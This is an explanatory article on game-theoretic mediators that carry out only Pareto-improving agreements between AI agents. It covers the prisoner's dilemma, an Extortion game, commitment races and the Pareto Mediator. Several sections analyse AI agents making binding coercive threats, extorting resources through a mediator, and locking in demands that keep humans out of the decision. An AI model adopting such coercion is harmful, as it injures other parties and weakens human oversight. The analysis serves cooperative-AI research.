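# Trusted AI mediators that implement only Pareto-improving agreements

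## What a mediator does and what a Pareto improvement is measured against

Two AI agents acting for different owners can miss out on a deal that would benefit both because neither can commit to doing its part. In game theory, a mediator is a third party that can help by acting, under a rule it has announced in advance, for any parties that choose to delegate their decisions to it. Parties that prefer to act on their own can still do so. An AI system could mediate between other AI systems, firms or states, and its rule could be to carry out only Pareto improvements, which are agreements that make someone better off and nobody worse off. Whether an agreement leaves anyone worse off depends on what it is compared with, and a party that makes threats has an incentive to try to change that point of comparison.

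AI agents have begun to bargain on people's behalf. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the company's Claude models spent one week representing both buyers and sellers in a classified marketplace for employees at its San Francisco office. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace*, 69 employees took part, each with a budget of $100 in gift cards. Colleagues in one office have plenty of reasons to honour a sale, but agents that work for strangers may have none. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) simulates AI agents trading with one another, and its instructions to the agents call a deal that nobody guarantees a "normal unenforceable trade".

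### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two agents, Row and Column, agree to swap datasets at noon on behalf of their firms. Each firm starts with a payoff of 1. Receiving the other firm's data adds 2, and giving away its own subtracts 1 because a rival now has it. If both agents send their data, each firm ends with 2. If one sends junk while the other sends real data, the first agent's firm ends with 3 and the other with 0. If both send junk, each firm stays at 1. These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, where sending the data is "cooperate" and sending junk is "defect". Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

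| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row and Column are the parties, agents that decide for themselves how to act and whether to use a mediator. They can be people, firms, states or AI systems. Row gains 1 by defecting whatever Column does, and the same is true for Column, so defecting is a dominant strategy for both. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing only its own. The game's only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each party 1 when both could have had 2.

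A conditional commitment would help. If Row could bind itself to cooperate if and only if Column cooperates, Column would get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it would cooperate. More talk would not help because, as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out, the players already know everything about the game, and each still prefers to defect whatever the other says or intends.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as a party binding itself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or disadvantageous. The commitment is credible when the others believe the party will follow through. People make commitments credible through contracts, courts and reputations, but it is not obvious that these would work for machines. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cautions that nobody knows how reliably an agent built on a language model will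 respond when told about a legal penalty or a public promise. It expects more in the short term from software such as smart contracts, which are programs that execute the terms of an agreement automatically.

### Mediators, advisers, arbitrators and escrow agents

A mediator in diplomacy or a divorce helps the parties talk, while a mediator in game theory can also act for them. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) describe it as a reliable entity that asks agents for the right to play on their behalf and then behaves in a prespecified way that depends on the messages they send it. It cannot enforce behaviour, since any agent may still play the game directly. An agent delegates when it gives the mediator the right to choose its action. The interaction without the mediator is the base game, and the interaction with the added option to delegate is the mediated game.

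In the dataset swap, both agents could let the mediator control their transfers, and it would send both files. A complete rule must also cover the case where only one agent delegates. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark in which language models design mediators for social dilemmas, each design therefore lists one action for every possible number of delegating players. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that an agent that delegates cannot pretend to commit and then deviate, because the mediator acts on the agent's behalf.

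An adviser has less power, since it only recommends. In the standard model, it draws a combination of actions at random from a distribution that everyone knows, and tells each party its own action. If each party does best by following the advice, given that the others follow theirs, the result is a correlated equilibrium. A traffic light works in roughly this way, since a driver who sees red gains nothing by going when the cross traffic sees green. But no advice can get a party to play a dominated action, so an adviser can't help in the prisoner's dilemma, where Row still gains 1 by defecting when told to cooperate.

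*Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games* (Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues) ranks these roles by power. The weakest is an authority that can only propose a solution to everyone at once, and it can do no better than the best Nash equilibrium. The adviser, which the paper calls a correlator, is next, followed by the mediator, which can reach a mediated equilibrium, where all parties prefer delegating to acting alone. The strongest is a dictator, who can impose the best outcome. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) likewise treats mediators as a middle ground between full central control and anarchy.

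An arbitrator issues a ruling that binds both sides. The parties still have to carry it out, and a court can usually enforce it if they don't. A mediator needs no court to enforce its decision on a party that has delegated its choice, and has no authority over one that hasn't. An escrow agent holds assets or secrets and releases them once the agreed conditions hold, without choosing anyone's actions. One AI system might well combine some of these jobs, for instance by mediating a choice and holding the goods meanwhile, but each job involves different powers and can be abused in different ways.

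### The Extortion game

Commitment looks less benign when one side can hurt the other. In the Extortion game, Row chooses Peace or Attack while Column chooses Keep or Pay. Row might be an agent that can knock out Column's servers, and the payment might be a grant of computing time.

| | Column keeps | Column pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Peace** | 3, 3 | 6, 1 |
| **Row: Attack** | 2, −5 | 5, −7 |

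Attacking lowers Row's payoff by 1 and Column's by 8, whether or not Column pays. Paying lowers Column's payoff by 2 and raises Row's by 3, whether or not Row attacks. So Peace is Row's dominant strategy and Keep is Column's, and the only equilibrium is (Peace, Keep), with payoffs (3, 3).

Row can announce that it will attack unless Column pays. This is a threat, meaning a declaration that one party will make another worse off than it would otherwise be unless the other complies. Suppose Column moves first, ignores the threat and keeps its resources. Row then gets 3 if it doesn't attack and 2 if it does, so it doesn't attack, and the threat was empty.

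In this version with turns, the plan "attack if Column keeps, stay peaceful if Column pays", together with a Column that pays, does form a Nash equilibrium. Given the plan, Column prefers 1 to −5, and Row gets 6 without attacking. The Effective Altruism Foundation, in a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, gives the usual reason for rejecting such equilibria. Theorists require subgame perfection, meaning that the parties' plans must also form an equilibrium in every later stage of the game, including stages that play never reaches. Row's plan to attack after Column keeps does not meet this requirement.

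The same agenda warns against relying too heavily on this result. A party that meets others repeatedly can earn credibility by carrying out its threats. People also reject insultingly low offers in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Rejecting an offer is, in effect, carrying out a threat at one's own cost, and AI systems trained in multi-agent environments may learn similar habits.

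A commitment device makes such habits unnecessary. If Row can bind itself to attack unless Column pays, Column gets 1 by paying and −5 by refusing, so it pays. Row then gets 6 instead of 3, without carrying out an attack that would lower its own payoff. The same kind of binding conditional commitment made cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Worse off than what?

Party i's payoff at outcome x is u_i(x). An outcome x is a Pareto improvement on a baseline b if u_i(x) ≥ u_i(b) for every party i, with strict inequality for at least one. The definition does not specify how b is determined.

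The outcome that Row extorts, (6, 1), is a Pareto improvement over Attack and Keep, at (2, −5), because Row gains 4 and Column gains 6. It is not a Pareto improvement over Peace and Keep, at (3, 3), because Column loses 2. A mediator that used the threatened attack as its baseline would therefore approve the payment and complete the extortion.

Bargaining theorists call the baseline the disagreement point, the outcome if talks fail. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, shows how much the agreement depends on how the parties arrive at this point. Under one well-studied solution, the CoCo value, each party names the fallback strategy that maximises its own payoff minus the other's. The parties then choose whatever yields the largest total and split the gain over the fallback equally. Diffractor objects that this rewards parties for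 inventing nasty options they never mean to use. If an option costs its owner nothing and the opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid it, the owner gains a $500 payment.

The Extortion game shows the same pattern. If Column keeps, Attack leaves Row 7 ahead of Column and Peace leaves them level, so Row names Attack as its fallback. Column's best fallback is Keep. The disagreement point is then (2, −5), with a total of −3. If the parties can transfer payoff between them like money, the best available total is 7 (from Peace and Pay), a gain of 10. Splitting that gain equally gives Row 7 and Column 0.

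Diffractor proposes a fallback in which each side's strategy is a best response to the other's, which means a Nash equilibrium or, better, a correlated equilibrium. The aim is that each side would still want to carry out its fallback if talks collapsed. Row would not want to attack, so the disagreement point is Peace and Keep. The surplus to share is then only 1, and each side gets 3.5.

An equilibrium baseline seems right for the Extortion game, where dominant strategies leave only one candidate for the fallback. But most games tend to have many correlated equilibria, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose among them. Nor does he have a settled account of a coalition's fallback when there are more than two parties, and he treats the matter as an open question. One reader objected that an equilibrium baseline gives agents a reason to change their own preferences before bargaining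 begins. Row, for example, could make Attack a best response by modifying itself to value the attack. Another suggestion in the discussion was to use what actually happens when bargaining breaks down, but nobody observes the conflicts that an agreement averted.

### Commitments that help cooperation without helping threats

Row's binding threat works because Column has no commitment of its own. If both sides have a commitment device, both may lose. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of some contested resource. It takes time for one AI to verify that the other has locked in its demand, and in that time both may lock in 60%. The demands then add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down.

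The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that it would solve the problem to make each demand revocable, so that it lapses if the other side has made an incompatible one. An AI may keep its demands unconditional because it expects that a rival that can see it will back down will demand more. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda models the situation as a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. Whoever visibly commits first wins, so each side has a reason to hurry.

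Hurried commitments are also hard to undo. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites the Soviet Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the leadership could no longer act. Such a threat may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives whoever makes it a reason to take humans out of the decision. Promises can also serve extortion, since ransomware is more effective when the attacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment.

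If commitment ability is dual-use in this way, it would be better to advance the cooperative kind faster than the coercive kind, which is the Center on Long-Term Risk's stated aim. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* suggests that multilateral devices such as legal contracts, which take effect only when several parties consent, may favour cooperation more than unilateral ones do. Row's threat is unilateral, while a mediator that acts only for those who delegate to it is closer to a contract. But requiring consent does not rule out coercion, because a Column that faces a binding threat made elsewhere will consent to pay. Banning everything coercive would not work either, since contracts themselves rely on the threat of punishment for breach.

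A mediator that carries out only Pareto improvements may be the kind of device people are looking for. We need to know why Row and Column would hand over their moves in a game where defecting is dominant, and whether AI agents actually delegate when they can. If a rule that checks only for improvement allows Row's extortion, we also need a test that would catch it. There may be ways to make bargaining less destructive without deciding who gets what. The mediator must also find agreements between parties that hide what they want, and then carry them out. The parties need reason to believe that it runs the rule it announced, that nobody has taken control of it, and that its agreements won't harm people outside them.

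## How delegation creates equilibria that the parties could not reach alone

A mediator for the dataset swap needs only two rules. If both Row and Column delegate, it sends both files. If only one delegates, it sends junk on that party's behalf. Each party in the prisoner's dilemma then has a third option, which is to delegate.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
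| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Row delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The four cells at the top left are the base game. In the other five, the mediator acts for whoever delegated. For example, if Row delegates and Column cooperates, the mediator defects for Row, so Row gets 3 and Column gets 0.

Delegating and defecting both give Row 3 if Column cooperates and 1 if Column defects. If Column delegates, Row gets 2 by delegating but only 1 by defecting. Delegating therefore weakly dominates defecting, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. It is also better than cooperating, whatever Column does. The same holds for Column, so both have good reason to delegate. If they do, each gets 2, and neither can gain by leaving, since a party that leaves gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating.

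The mediator doesn't change the payoffs, and every pair of payoffs in the new cells already appears in the base game. It gives Row a way to cooperate only if Column does too. Row can use it without trusting Column, because if Column defects, Row does no worse by delegating than by defecting.

Mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium, though. If Row is sure Column will defect, Row gets 1 whether it defects or delegates, so it gains nothing by switching.

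### What a mediator can make stable

The general version works for any number of parties. For each set T of parties that might delegate, the mediator announces ψ_T, a probability distribution over the combinations of actions it could play for the members of T. If the parties in T delegate and the others choose actions b for themselves, party i's expected payoff is

Σ ψ_T(a_T) · u_i(a_T, b),

where the sum runs over all combinations a_T that the mediator might draw for T. Davis and colleagues define a mediated equilibrium as a mediator for which "everyone delegates" is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game.

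Delegation by everyone is a Nash equilibrium if no party can do better by being the only one to stay out. So the mediator's rule matters in two situations, when everyone delegates and when all but one party does. Most of the mediator's power comes from its actions in the second situation, because they determine what a party can expect if it stays out.

A party's security level is the most it can guarantee itself on average, whatever the others do. No party will accept less than this from a mediator, since it could stay out and secure that much alone. But if only one party stays out, the mediator can hold it to its security level by having all the others play whatever hurts it most. This follows from the minimax theorem, provided the mediator can randomise. An outcome can therefore be a mediated equilibrium if and only if it gives every party at least its security level. In the prisoner's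 dilemma that level is 1, because either party can always defect.

Davis and colleagues study these equilibria in games where computing jobs compete for machines. In a version of one of their examples, ten equal jobs have different owners, and each owner must pick one of two machines. The first machine takes 1.1 hours however many jobs use it. The second takes an hour if all ten jobs use it, and no time if nine or fewer do. The second machine is better for each owner whatever the others do, so all ten choose it and wait an hour.

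Suppose a mediator announces that if all ten owners delegate, it will pick one job at random for the first machine and send the other nine to the second. If anyone stays out, it will send every job it controls to the second machine. If all ten delegate, each owner can expect to wait 0.11 hours, while an owner who stays out would wait at least an hour. So everyone delegates, and the total wait falls from 10 hours to 1.1.

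However, the owner who loses the draw waits 1.1 hours, compared with one hour without the mediator. The arrangement is a Pareto improvement before the draw, when everyone expects to gain, but not after it. A mediator that promises to carry out only Pareto improvements has to specify whether it judges them before or after the draw. If it judges them after the draw, it could not run this lottery without compensating the loser.

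Each party's security level limits what mediation can achieve, as another of Davis and colleagues' examples shows. Two jobs, one of size 1 and one of size 2.41, can each go to a fast or a slow machine. The wait on the fast machine equals the total size of the jobs there, and the slow machine takes about 3.83 times as long for the same load. If each job's wait is weighted by its size, the total is lowest when the small job is on the slow machine and the large job is on the fast one. But the small job would then wait 3.83, and its owner can guarantee a wait of 3.41 or less by choosing the fast machine, even if the large job goes there too. No threat can therefore make the owner accept the slow machine every time. The total weighted wait in the best mediated equilibrium is about 21% above the minimum.

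### Groups that leave together

Even if no party would leave alone, several might do better by leaving together. Peleg and Procaccia's *Mediators and Truthful Voting* gives an example with five voters and four candidates, where the candidate with the most votes wins. Two voters rank candidate a first. The other three each have a different favourite, but all rank a last. If everyone votes honestly, a wins with two votes.

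A mediator could stop any single voter from leaving by having the other four elect the candidate that voter likes least. But if the three voters who dislike candidate a leave together and all vote for b, they have a majority, and the mediator's two remaining votes cannot change the result.

In 1959 the game theorist Robert Aumann defined a strong equilibrium as one where no group of players can all gain by changing their actions together. Monderer and Tennenholtz applied this idea to games with a mediator, first in a 2006 conference paper and then in *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009). A strong mediated equilibrium is a strong equilibrium of the mediated game. Mutual delegation in the dataset swap qualifies because no cell in the table gives both parties more than 2. Mutual defection does not qualify, since Row and Column could both gain by switching to delegation together.

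Such equilibria are rare without a mediator. Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* summarises when a mediator can create them in symmetric games, where the parties have the same options and it makes no difference which party is which. Suppose there are n parties and we want stability against every group of up to k of them. If n is divisible by k! (1 × 2 × … × k), some mediator can achieve this while giving the parties the highest possible total payoff. Such a mediator is therefore guaranteed to exist for pairs if n is even, and for groups of up to three if n is a multiple of six. If n isn't divisible by k!, such a mediator may or may not exist.

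Tennenholtz points out that Israel's parliament has 120 members, which is 5 factorial, so in any symmetric game among them a mediator could create an equilibrium that is stable against deviations by groups of up to five. Members can't hand over their votes, but he suggests they could commit to following the mediator's algorithm instead.

Stability against groups of every size requires a symmetric game that is also balanced, meaning that its core is not empty. Roughly, the players must be able to divide the total payoff so that no group could do better on its own. Neither result covers the Extortion game, which isn't symmetric because Row can attack and Column can't.

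### What the mediator can see

So far the mediator has known only who delegated. Peleg and Procaccia call this a simple mediator, which has to choose one punishment that works against anything a holdout might try. An informed mediator also sees what the holdouts do, so it can choose a different punishment for each case.

*Routing Mediators*, by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, studies how much a mediator can achieve with different amounts of information. Its main example is a communication network in which all messages pass through a router. A mediator on the router can't alter the messages of parties that don't delegate to it, but it can see which paths they have chosen before it sends the delegating parties' traffic. It announces a conditional contract that lists what it will do for the parties that delegate, given every possible combination of actions by those that don't.

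This extra information helps in games that aren't symmetric. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's *Group Dominant Strategies* restates their earlier result that an informed mediator can create a strong equilibrium in any "minimally fair" game, with any number of parties. In these games, everyone has the same options, and parties that choose the same option get the same payoff. Jobs of different sizes that share machines can form such a game. The equilibrium is the max-min fair outcome, where the worst-off party does as well as possible.

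The two researchers also consider a much stronger kind of stability, in which no group can gain by deviating even if the parties outside it behave unpredictably. The mediator in the prisoner's dilemma achieves this without seeing anyone's actions, but the researchers argue that this is, in a sense, the only game where that is possible.

An informed mediator must be able to observe every party's moves, including those of parties that have refused to use it. That may be reasonable for a router, but it is a lot to ask rival firms or states to accept such monitoring.

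### Conditional commitments without a mediator

Parties can also make their actions conditional on each other's without delegating to a third party. An unconditional commitment would not produce mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because Column would still defect if Row were bound to cooperate.

Tennenholtz's program equilibrium, from 2004, solves this by having each party submit a computer program that can read the other party's program before choosing an action. Row might submit a program that cooperates if Column's program is identical to it, and defects otherwise. Both parties then cooperate if Column submits the same program, while Column gets at most 1 if it submits anything else. No mediator has to choose anyone's action, but the parties must be able to inspect each other's code and be sure that nobody can replace it afterwards. Checking for identical code is also brittle,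 because the check fails if the programs differ by a single character, even when they behave the same way.

In 2010, Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet proved a broader result, called a commitment folk theorem, for two parties whose commitments can depend on each other. Folk theorems show that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria, usually every feasible outcome that gives each party at least its security level. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz point out that the commitment folk theorem rests on a completely different model of interaction from theirs, but the same limit applies to mediators.

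The extra equilibria come from conditional commitment, whether or not a mediator provides it. They can lead to bad outcomes as well as good ones. A party's security level is what it can guarantee itself even if the others do their worst, so it can be far below what the party gets in the base game.

### Punishing by returning to the base game

A mediator doesn't have to push holdouts down to their security level. In the dataset swap, it responds to a holdout by defecting, which is what the other party would have done anyway. Theorem 1 of *CoopEval* generalises this approach. If a game has a Nash equilibrium e, and another combination of actions x gives every party i a higher payoff, u_i(x) > u_i(e), then with a mediator the parties can get the payoffs of x in a subgame perfect equilibrium. The same is true if they can sign contracts about payments, or if they are likely enough to keep playing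 and can see enough of one another's past behaviour.

The mediator in the proof plays x if everyone delegates. If anyone does not delegate, it plays each delegating party's part of the old equilibrium e. In CoopEval's version of the game, the parties first propose mediators and vote on which to use, so the proof must cover that stage too. Each party plans to propose this mediator, approve only this mediator, and delegate to it if it wins. If any other mediator wins, each party does not delegate and plays its own part of e.

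We can work backwards to see that no party wants to deviate from this plan. If the wrong mediator wins, everyone else plays e, and a party's best response to e is its own part of e. If the right mediator wins, everyone else delegates. A party that stays out then faces the other parts of e and gets at most u_i(e), which is less than the u_i(x) it would get by delegating. Every party therefore wants the right mediator to win, so it proposes and votes for that mediator.

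When x is mutual cooperation and e is mutual defection, this is the mediator we started with. Everyone does better under x than under e, so x is a Pareto improvement on e. But if the base game has several equilibria, x could improve on one of them and still leave someone worse off than they would be in another.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the parties will reach x, either. In CoopEval's social dilemmas, universal defection remains a subgame perfect equilibrium even with the mediator, because no party gains by being the only one to delegate.

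A mediator with money could solve this problem. Tennenholtz describes a separate kind of mediator that can't act for anyone but can make credible promises to pay. These promises can make each party's part in a Nash equilibrium a dominant strategy, and the mediator need not pay anything if the parties follow through. The mediator would have to pay to do the same for an outcome that isn't an equilibrium, such as cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma without delegation. But once delegation has made an outcome an equilibrium, promises of payment can steer the parties towards it.

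Suppose the mediator in the dataset swap promises to pay 0.5 to any party that delegates when the other doesn't. Row gets 3.5 by delegating if Column cooperates, 1.5 if Column defects, and 2 if Column delegates. Defecting would give Row 3, 1 and 1 in the same three cases. Delegating is strictly better in every case, so both parties delegate and the mediator never has to pay. The mediator still needs enough money or credit for the parties to believe it would pay.

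### Mediated equilibria that leave a party worse off

Theorem 1 yields no improvement in the Extortion game, because Peace and Keep gives each party 3 and no other combination gives both of them more. A mediator that maximizes total payoff would still choose Peace and Pay, which gives a total of 7 instead of 6. It can bring about that outcome with a harsher punishment.

A Punishing Mediator uses the parties that delegate to harm those that don't. In this version, if everyone delegates, it plays the combination of actions with the highest total payoff. If only one of two parties delegates, it plays whichever of that party's actions leaves the other with the lowest payoff, assuming the other responds as well as it can. Here, the mediator attacks if only Row delegates and keeps Column's resources if only Column delegates.

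| | Column keeps | Column pays | Column delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: Peace** | 3, 3 | 6, 1 | 3, 3 |
| **Row: Attack** | 2, −5 | 5, −7 | 2, −5 |
| **Row delegates** | 2, −5 | 5, −7 | 6, 1 |

If Column delegates, Row gets 6 by delegating and at most 3 by staying out. If Row delegates, Column gets 1 by delegating and at most −5 by staying out. So mutual delegation is a Nash equilibrium. Compared with the base game, this equilibrium raises Row's payoff from 3 to 6 and lowers Column's from 3 to 1.

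Column delegated voluntarily, and was right to, given what the mediator would have done otherwise. But Column would have been better off if the mediator had never existed. So when every party chooses to use a mediator, we can conclude only that each preferred delegating to being the one left outside. The mediator's agreements may still not be Pareto improvements on the base game.

Delegating to the mediator also lets Row commit to its threat, which it could not do in the base game. Once Row has delegated, the mediator attacks on Row's behalf if Column stays out, and Row can no longer change its mind.

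Column can't protect itself by choosing a dominant strategy. For Column, delegating weakly dominates keeping its resources. Column does equally well either way if Row chooses Peace or Attack, and does better by delegating if Row delegates. If Row expects Column to follow this reasoning, Row will delegate too. Column then gives up resources because of the same reasoning that led both parties to cooperate in the dataset swap.

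Requiring stability against groups doesn't help either, because mutual delegation here is a strong mediated equilibrium. Row would lose by joining Column in returning to Peace and Keep. A mediator could also make delegating strictly dominant for both parties by promising 1.5 to any party that delegated alone, and it would never have to pay because both would delegate.

Peace and Keep is still an equilibrium of the mediated game. If Column can visibly and irrevocably refuse to delegate before Row decides, Row gets 3 from Peace and 2 from delegating, so it chooses Peace. But if Row visibly delegates first, Column pays. As with the threats and demands in the last section, each side has a reason to commit before the other does.

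Under other rules, Column could do even worse, down to its security level of −5. If both parties delegate, the mediator could play Attack and Pay three times out of four and Peace and Pay the rest of the time. Column then averages −5, the same as it would get by keeping its resources and suffering the attack. Row averages 5.25, more than the 3 it would get by leaving. Mutual delegation remains an equilibrium even though the mediator usually attacks Column after it has agreed to delegate and pay.

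An informed mediator can punish a party that stays out more harshly than a simple mediator can. Suppose Column can put its data on either of two servers, and an attack destroys only the data on one of them. A simple mediator has to guess which server to attack, so if Column stays out, it loses 4 on average and ends up with −1. An informed mediator sees where the data is and attacks that server, leaving Column with −5. This ability lets an informed mediator support fair outcomes in more games, but it also lets the mediator extract more from a party that would rather stay out.

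The harm to Column comes from the mediator's rule for a lone delegator, so changing that rule would prevent it. If the mediator chose Peace for Row whenever Column stayed out, as Theorem 1's mediator would, Column could get 3 by keeping its resources and would have no reason to delegate for 1. But the designer would need to know which equilibrium to return to, which is easy here but may not be in a game with many equilibria. The Pareto Mediator avoids this choice by starting from the actions the parties submit.

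## A mediator that only improves on the submitted choices, and how a threat gets past it

Stephen McAleer and four colleagues proposed the Pareto Mediator in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*. Each party submits the action it would take on its own, and the mediator uses those actions as the baseline, so its designer doesn't have to decide in advance which equilibrium to return to if someone stays out. The rule has four steps.

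1. Each party i submits an action s_i and a delegation bit d_i, which is 1 if it wants to delegate and 0 if it doesn't.
2. The mediator computes u_i(s), the payoff party i would get if everyone played the action they submitted.
3. If fewer than two parties delegate, everyone plays their submitted action.
4. If two or more delegate, the mediator considers every combination of actions it could play for them while the other parties do what they submitted. It rules out any combination that gives a delegating party less than u_i(s). From the rest, it plays the one with the highest total payoff for the delegating parties.

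If D is the set of delegating parties, the mediator in step 4 chooses the combination s′ that solves

maximise Σ u_i(s′) over i in D,
subject to u_i(s′) ≥ u_i(s) for every i in D, and s′_j = s_j for every j outside D.

A solution always exists, because the submitted actions meet both constraints. McAleer and colleagues use the sum of payoffs but note that any other measure of joint welfare could replace it. The constraints protect only the parties that delegate.

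In the dataset swap, each party now has four options. It can cooperate or defect on its own, or it can delegate to the mediator and submit either action.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates, submits Cooperate | Column delegates, submits Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Row delegates, submits Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
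| **Row delegates, submits Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The mediator changes only the bottom-right cell. If both parties delegate and submit Defect, the baseline is (1, 1). Mutual cooperation gives both more, so the mediator sends both files. Neither party can gain by switching to another option, and no joint switch would benefit both, so this is a strong equilibrium. Mutual defection without delegation is still an equilibrium, as it was with the simpler mediator.

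A party that delegates and submits Cooperate can do badly. If Row does this while Column delegates and submits Defect, the baseline is (0, 3). No other outcome gives Column 3, so the mediator has to leave Row with 0. Delegating and submitting Defect is never worse for Row than any other option, and the same is true for Column. Both parties therefore delegate and submit Defect, and the mediator replaces mutual defection with mutual cooperation.

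This is harmless here, since each party really would have defected. But the rule doesn't require a party to submit what it would have done. McAleer and colleagues say their approach has no notion of truthfully reporting one's preferences, and count this as an advantage because it avoids well-known impossibility results about voting. It also lets a party choose its submission to influence the mediator.

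### What the rule guarantees to two parties

McAleer and colleagues prove two propositions about two-player games. Proposition 1 is that delegating to the Pareto Mediator is weakly dominant, which means that whatever action a party has in mind, it does at least as well by submitting that action and delegating as by playing it directly.

Suppose Row submits an action and delegates. If Column doesn't delegate, the mediator does nothing, and Row gets what it would have got without delegating. If Column does delegate, the mediator can only choose outcomes that give Row at least u_Row(s), which is again what Row would have got without delegating. Row therefore never loses by delegating, and it gains whenever the mediator finds an outcome that Row prefers.

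The proposition compares delegating and not delegating for the same submitted action, with Column's choice held fixed. It doesn't establish which action to submit. It also doesn't compare the mediated game with one without a mediator, where Row and Column might have chosen different actions.

Proposition 2 states that the players' total payoff in any pure Nash equilibrium (one where nobody randomises) in which both delegate is at least as high as in any pure Nash equilibrium of the base game. In the dataset swap, the total rises from 2 to 4. McAleer and colleagues combine the two propositions to argue that if two players keep switching to their best response until neither wants to change, they will often both end up delegating. Their total payoff should then be no lower than the same process could have reached without the mediator.

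Proposition 2 is correct when each party has only two actions, but can fail when a party has more. In one such game, Row chooses Top or Bottom and Column chooses Left, Middle or Right.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5, 2 | 3, 0 | 8, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 3 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |

The base game has two pure equilibria: (Top, Left), with a total payoff of 7, and (Bottom, Middle), with a total payoff of 8. If both parties delegate and submit Top and Left, the mediator leaves them at (5, 2), because no other outcome gives Row at least 5 and Column at least 2.

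If Row submitted Bottom instead, the baseline would be (0, 3) and the mediator would move them to (4, 4), so Row would get 4 instead of 5. If Column submitted Middle instead, the baseline would be (3, 0), and the mediator would choose Top and Right because their total of 9 is the highest available. Column would then get 1 instead of 2. Column would also get 1 by submitting Right, and neither party can do better by deviating alone. It is therefore an equilibrium for both parties to delegate and submit Top and Left. Their total is 7, which is lower than the 8 available in the base game.

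The published proof wrongly assumes that if the baseline is worse for both parties than an old equilibrium, the mediator will choose an outcome at least as good for both as that equilibrium. The mediator maximises the sum of the payoffs, so it can choose (8, 1) instead of (4, 4), even though (8, 1) is worse for Column. The failure is mild in this example because the parties could also have been stuck at Top and Left without a mediator, but the mediator isn't guaranteed to move them to the better equilibrium.

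### The 2021 simulations

McAleer and colleagues emphasize these propositions less than what happens while agents are still learning. A Punishing Mediator, which uses those who delegate to harm those who don't, works well once everybody has delegated. Until then, an agent that delegates may get a lower payoff because it has to punish others. The researchers compared the two mediators in four simulated settings. In the first three, the agents were simple learners that usually repeated whatever had earned the highest payoff so far and sometimes tried something at random, less often over time.

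The researchers began with random games, drawing every payoff independently between 0 and 1. With two players and two actions each, the Punishing Mediator could match the Pareto Mediator's total payoff. It fell further behind in games with more players or actions, and very few agents delegated to it in games with many actions. They found the mediators' choices by searching every outcome, which limited them to small games because the number of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of players.

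In the matching game, every agent picks a partner, and two agents earn a reward only if they pick each other. The Pareto Mediator pairs up delegating agents that would otherwise have no match. The Punishing Mediator breaks up any match between an agent that delegated and one that didn't. Agents earned much more with the Pareto Mediator than with the Punishing Mediator or no mediator. Its advantage grew with the number of agents, probably because two agents are less likely to pick each other by chance in a larger group.

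The restaurant game was closer to a real service. The researchers used Yelp reviews from Massachusetts, by people who had reviewed at least five places, to build a recommender system that predicted how much each diner would enjoy each restaurant. The 300 restaurants had random capacities from 1 to 10. If too many diners booked the same one, each diner's payoff was multiplied by the chance of getting a table. When a single diner refused to delegate, the Punishing Mediator sent everyone else to a restaurant that diner had chosen, so almost nobody got a table.

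The Pareto Mediator assigned delegating diners to free tables, but never at a restaurant they liked less than the one they had submitted. This is stricter than the general rule, because the mediator couldn't move a diner from an overbooked restaurant to one they liked slightly less that had a free table, even if the diner would have preferred that. McAleer and colleagues describe the method as an approximation, chosen because a computer can solve it quickly.

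When the predictions matched the diners' true preferences, the Pareto Mediator's total payoff came close to that of a central planner who assigns everyone a restaurant. In another version, diners also had private tastes that the platform couldn't see and that outweighed the predictions. The Pareto Mediator still did better than no mediator, and much better than the central planner, who often sent people to restaurants they didn't want.

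That second version also shows a weakness in the guarantee. The mediator checks that nobody is worse off by using its own estimates of their payoffs. If those estimates are wrong, its check can miss that a delegating diner is worse off. The diners' right to stop delegating protected them, and many of them used it.

The last setting was Cleanup, a grid world in which two agents earn rewards by eating apples. Waste collects in a river and slows the growth of new apples. Cleaning the river benefits both agents but has a downside for the agent that does it, and each agent can also fire a beam that penalises the other. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, and at the start of each episode they chose whether to delegate all their remaining moves. With the Pareto Mediator, they learned to delegate 100% of the time. They never learned to delegate to the Punishing Mediator, because when one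 agent delegated, the other usually had not, and both then got low rewards.

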